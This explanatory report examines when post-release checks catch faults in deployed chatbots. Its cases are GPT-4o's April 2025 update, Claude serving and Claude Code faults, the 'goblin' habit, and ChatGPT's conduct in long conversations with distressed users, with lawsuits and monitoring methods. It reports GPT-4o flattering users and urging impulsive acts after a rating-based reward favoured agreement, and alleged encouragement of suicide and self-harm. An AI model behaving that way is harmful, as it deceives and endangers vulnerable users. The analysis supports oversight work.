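OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several faults in models already in use. In most of these cases, the developer had tested a change before release and liked the results, but user complaints then revealed a problem. Like other published cases, these accounts probably over-represent faults that outsiders noticed, but they give dates and causes in much more detail than most public records of hiring tools or benefits models.

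### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, its responses validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

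OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The new score and some other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

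Before release, the update generally did well in tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. The small share of users who were given the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with everyone else's, seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each model before launch felt that this one was "slightly off".

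None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave had an entire section against it. Managers weighed good test results against a few colleagues' unease and decided to release the model.

Staff then spent two days monitoring use of the new version and reading user feedback. By Sunday 27 April they could see a problem with its behaviour. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

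A scheduled reassessment would almost certainly have come too late, since the episode lasted five days. A review earlier in the year might have done more. OpenAI wrote afterwards that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before. The company hadn't chosen this change in use, so no release prompted anyone to reconsider the tests. A reviewer who asked in January what people were now using the chatbot for would have had good reason to add a test for sycophancy before April.

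### Faults around the model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in August and September 2025 in the computers and software that run its Claude models. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, started going to servers set up for much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers made these errors far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, they affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Two other faults began on 25 and 26 August. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

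Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints. It opened an investigation late in the month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, and staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change to the servers. Anthropic deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were noisy. For example, suppose a model normally answers 80% of a test's questions correctly, but only 40% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the score falls by about 0.3 points, while two fault-free runs of 1,000 different questions would typically differ by more than a point by chance. If 16% do, the score falls by 6.4 points,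 which should be visible, but only if the test runs on the same servers that customers use. Anthropic has since promised to test on those servers continuously.

Much the same thing happened again in spring 2026, this time with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company reduced how long the models reason by default, because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen.
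- On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. Because of a bug, the program went on deleting it at every later step, so Claude seemed forgetful.
- On 16 April it told the models to keep their final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and coding quality suffered.

The models themselves had not changed. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but its staff and tests could not reproduce the problems at first. Many employees were using a different version of the program from customers. The strongest outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 saved sessions and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's explanation does not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms match closely.

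Anthropic's tests had already shown that the first change made answers slightly worse and waits much shorter, and the company thought most people would accept that. It reversed the decision after users told it they wouldn't. The third change comes closest to a successful reassessment, although staff investigated only because customers had complained. Weeks of testing had found no drop in quality, but during the investigation they ran a broader set of tests with individual instructions removed, and one test showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it.

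### Goblins

OpenAI's models developed a harmless fault slowly enough that scheduled reviews could have caught it. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few of its answers asked colleagues to count that too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word had become 175% more common since the launch. Nobody found this alarming, and the investigation went no further until GPT-5.4 used the word much more often a few months later.

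Staff found the cause by breaking the results down by use. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality at the time, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Training for that personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI then trained on some of the model's own answers, so the habit spread to responses for people who had never chosen the personality. This feedback loop is similar to the one in police records, which reflect where officers have already patrolled.

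OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, but it had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often. A developer that finds a fault in one model may therefore have to look for it in the next. In November, OpenAI had the data and had noticed the increase, but saw no reason to look further. If it had done the same breakdown then, it could probably have removed the cause before GPT-5.5's training began.

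### The odds for a quarterly check

If a fault lasts *d* days and checks happen every *T* days on dates unrelated to the fault, the chance that a check falls during the fault is *d/T*, capped at 1. The table applies this to checks 91 days apart.

| Fault | Began | Fix or withdrawal | Days | Chance that a quarterly check falls in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 | 5% |
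| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 | 33% |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 | 9% |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 | 37% |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 | 16% |
| Claude Code: word limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 | 4% |
| ChatGPT: goblins | November 2025 | Mid-March 2026 | About 120 | 100% |

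These odds are an upper bound, because the check would also have to measure the right thing. Several of these changes had already passed the developers' own reviews before release, which were in effect reviews triggered by change.

### Delusion, suicide and long conversations

The most serious reports concern people who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months while they became deluded or suicidal. Much of what the public knows comes from bereaved families. One family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in conversations with their teenage son, six times as often as he did, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. A test that examines one answer at a time can't detect this degradation. For example,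 ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer its safeguards were supposed to prevent.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users might be at risk. The numbers of people in the table assume 800 million weekly users. Raicu, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, quotes that figure from OpenAI's chief executive when discussing the estimates.

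| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. The figures count users who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been unwell anyway, and some may have got help because of what the chatbot told them.

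OpenAI also wrote a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of the three problems. On the mental health test, the version of GPT-5 released only two months earlier, in August 2025, behaved as the company wanted 27% of the time, and the updated version did so 92% of the time. The rate rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so these percentages don't measure how often the models behaved as intended in ordinary conversations.

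The improvement may be overstated, because OpenAI used the same definitions of good behaviour to train the new model and to grade it. Clinicians who compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's found 39% to 52% fewer bad ones, a substantial but smaller gain. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by a further 50%. The company gave no starting rate, so the share of safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

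This is the case where scheduled reassessment had the best chance of helping, because the harm built up over months and OpenAI stored the conversations. There was also an early warning in February 2024, when, as Williams and Scurrell describe, a fourteen-year-old who had allegedly become dependent on another company's AI companion died by suicide. Quarterly reviews from then on would have given OpenAI about six chances to test long conversations before August 2025.

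It might not have used them. In May 2025, after the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its process for releasing models. In late October, almost six months later, it announced that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

### What the states allege

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters and left children addicted. The Attorney General also alleges, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, that OpenAI ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia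 and coached people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). California sued in November over the company's safety claims and the danger its models pose to the public (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuit by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with stricter limits and parental controls.

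The company also told reporters that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or similar purposes. This is a weak defence against these allegations, which concern the small share of teenagers who use it heavily. An average can hide their use, just as a combined impact ratio can hide a disparity in one job. If 99% of teenagers spent ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and 1% spent five hours, the average would be about 13 minutes.

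*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites earlier suits by parents, so the state was relying partly on harms that families had found. Florida's allegation about ignored warnings matters most for the value of reassessment. If OpenAI's staff had identified the danger and managers did nothing, more reviews would have produced more warnings that managers ignored, and the remedy is enforcement. If nobody at the company had looked at long conversations, a better review could have saved lives. OpenAI's internal records should show which is closer to the truth, and the courts may be able to obtain them.

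### What carries over from automated decision systems

Keeping old versions is at least as useful for frontier models as for hiring tools. OpenAI could undo its update in about a day because it still had the previous GPT-4o, and Laurenzo could show a decline because she had kept her old sessions. New York's published audits usually omit even the version of the tool. A frontier model's record needs to cover the system prompt, default settings and servers as well as the model, since all three of the Claude Code problems arose outside the model.

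Breaking results down by use also helps. Goblins looked like a minor quirk until somebody separated the Nerdy responses from the rest. At first, 0.8% of Anthropic's requests were misrouted, but about 30% of Claude Code's users eventually had at least one misrouted request. Those users were likely to have more, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. An average over all requests would not have shown how often they were affected, just as pymetrics' overall figures did not show which positions had adverse impact.

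Tests on invented cases need checking against real use, whether the system selects job applicants or answers questions. Amsterdam's welfare model and GPT-4o both did well in trials before launch, then performed badly in public use. Someone must also be responsible for acting on what the check finds. OpenAI's testers rightly suspected a problem with the April update but had no power to stop it. The company has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even if other metrics are good.

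### What does not carry over

An auditor can measure how often a model that decides benefits claims rejects applicants from each group, but no such rate covers everything people ask ChatGPT to do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow systems. Assessments under these standards start from the system's purpose, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to sum up briefly. An auditor could assess particular uses, such as advice on medicines, but would have to decide which uses matter before knowing where the harm is.

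The outcomes are also harder to judge than in fraud cases, where an investigator can usually establish whether a claim was false. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether a chatbot's replies to people in distress were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Even perfect grades wouldn't measure whether users were better or worse off a month later.

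However, the developer of a frontier model has far more data than a New York employer, which has only its own applicants. OpenAI could estimate how often rare signs of distress appeared across all of ChatGPT, and then measure whether a new model responded better. A developer can also change the model for everyone within days, whereas many healthcare organisations kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after its replacement came out.

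These advantages have limits. A developer that publishes a model's weights can neither see how people use the copies nor withdraw them. Central control also spreads mistakes quickly. OpenAI gave its sycophantic update to hundreds of millions of people in two days, while a badly designed résumé screener harms only one employer's applicants. OpenAI had also released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so testing before each update probably matters more for a model like that than for a benefits model that stays the same for years.

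### Monitoring by user group

Williams and Scurrell divide life into six stages to correct for developers' focus on adult users. They identify five characteristics that affect how easily a person comes to harm: how well they understand what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, whether they are still learning a skill that the system performs for them, how much money or authority they control, and how likely the system is to replace human company. Four of the five are concerning in people over 65, the most at any stage, but most existing protections are for children.

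Outside evaluators would use different measures for each stage of life. For teenagers, they would track how long it takes to end a session and how contact with AI compares with contact with people. For older users, they would check whether confidence in the AI's answers still matches their accuracy. Repeating these measurements over months could reveal growing dependence. The proposal is untested and includes hypotheses, such as the idea that relying on AI stops young people from acquiring skills.

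Developers and regulators would probably have to do the work, because few of the developers' customers seem ready to do it. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored the AI systems they used, and only 9% of small firms did.

Monitoring for rare harms requires scanning many messages. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. A developer would need about 630 such messages from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of bad replies to them from 9% to 14%. If its software finds 90% of these messages and wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000, the developer must scan about seven million messages per period. The software will flag roughly 7,600, of which 7,000 are false alarms. Separate results for six age groups would require scanning several times as many messages.

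### Comparing harm with exposure

To avoid relying on raw incident counts, Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating trends in harm per use from public information. An analyst defines the harm precisely, such as conversations in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal user or fails to discourage them. The analyst then estimates the number of harmful cases, *H*, and the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred, *E*, in two successive periods:

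change in harm per exposure = ln(*H*₂/*H*₁) − ln(*E*₂/*E*₁)

Suppose harmful conversations rise from 1,000 to 1,500 while conversations about suicide double from one million to two million. The log growth in harm minus the log growth in exposure is 0.41 − 0.69 = −0.29, which means harm per conversation has fallen by a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues call this "mitigating", because more people face the risk but each faces less of it. If harm per conversation had risen instead, they would call it "escalating" and recommend urgent attention. When exposure falls, they call a harm "concentrating" if the risk rises for the people who remain and "receding" if it falls.

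The method requires few resources, but the data are often too poor for it. If each of the four numbers in the example could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the chance that harm per conversation actually fell is only about two in three. The method therefore lets the analyst decline to classify a harm.

Their own example shows how misleading a raw count can be. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Only six of the 2025 entries were about individuals. Others described safety tests or large groups of people, and one of those used a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company that measures a problem and publishes the result can therefore make its record look thousands of times worse than that of a competitor that doesn't measure it.

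### The privacy objection

Monitoring by age group requires a developer to know or guess each user's age, and tracking distress requires software, and sometimes people, to read what users may never have told anyone else. For example, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" in 2026. When ChatGPT detects a serious risk, a separate model writes short notes that can affect ChatGPT's responses in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its tests they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain errors about a person's state of mind.

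The Florida Attorney General's complaint blames the company for suicides and also objects to its collection of private information about users' health, finances, relationships and children. These positions are compatible because the state objects to collecting the data for profit. But a developer that studied intimate conversations more closely for safety would hold more of this information. Users who knew their conversations were being studied might also stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who have nobody else to tell.

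Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can read conversations that users haven't reported, and the company found that these limits made the 2025 faults harder to investigate.

How much a check intrudes on users' privacy depends on the harm. A developer can find misrouted requests by sending its own test questions to the live servers, without reading users' conversations, and can test for sycophancy in much the same way. Emotional dependence develops in a particular person over time, so to study it a developer could recruit volunteers who agree to share their conversations and answer questions every few months about their sleep, mood and friendships. This would also supply some of the missing evidence on outcomes. However, the people in most danger may be the least likely to volunteer, and teenagers would need permission from parents who may not know how much their children use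 the chatbot.
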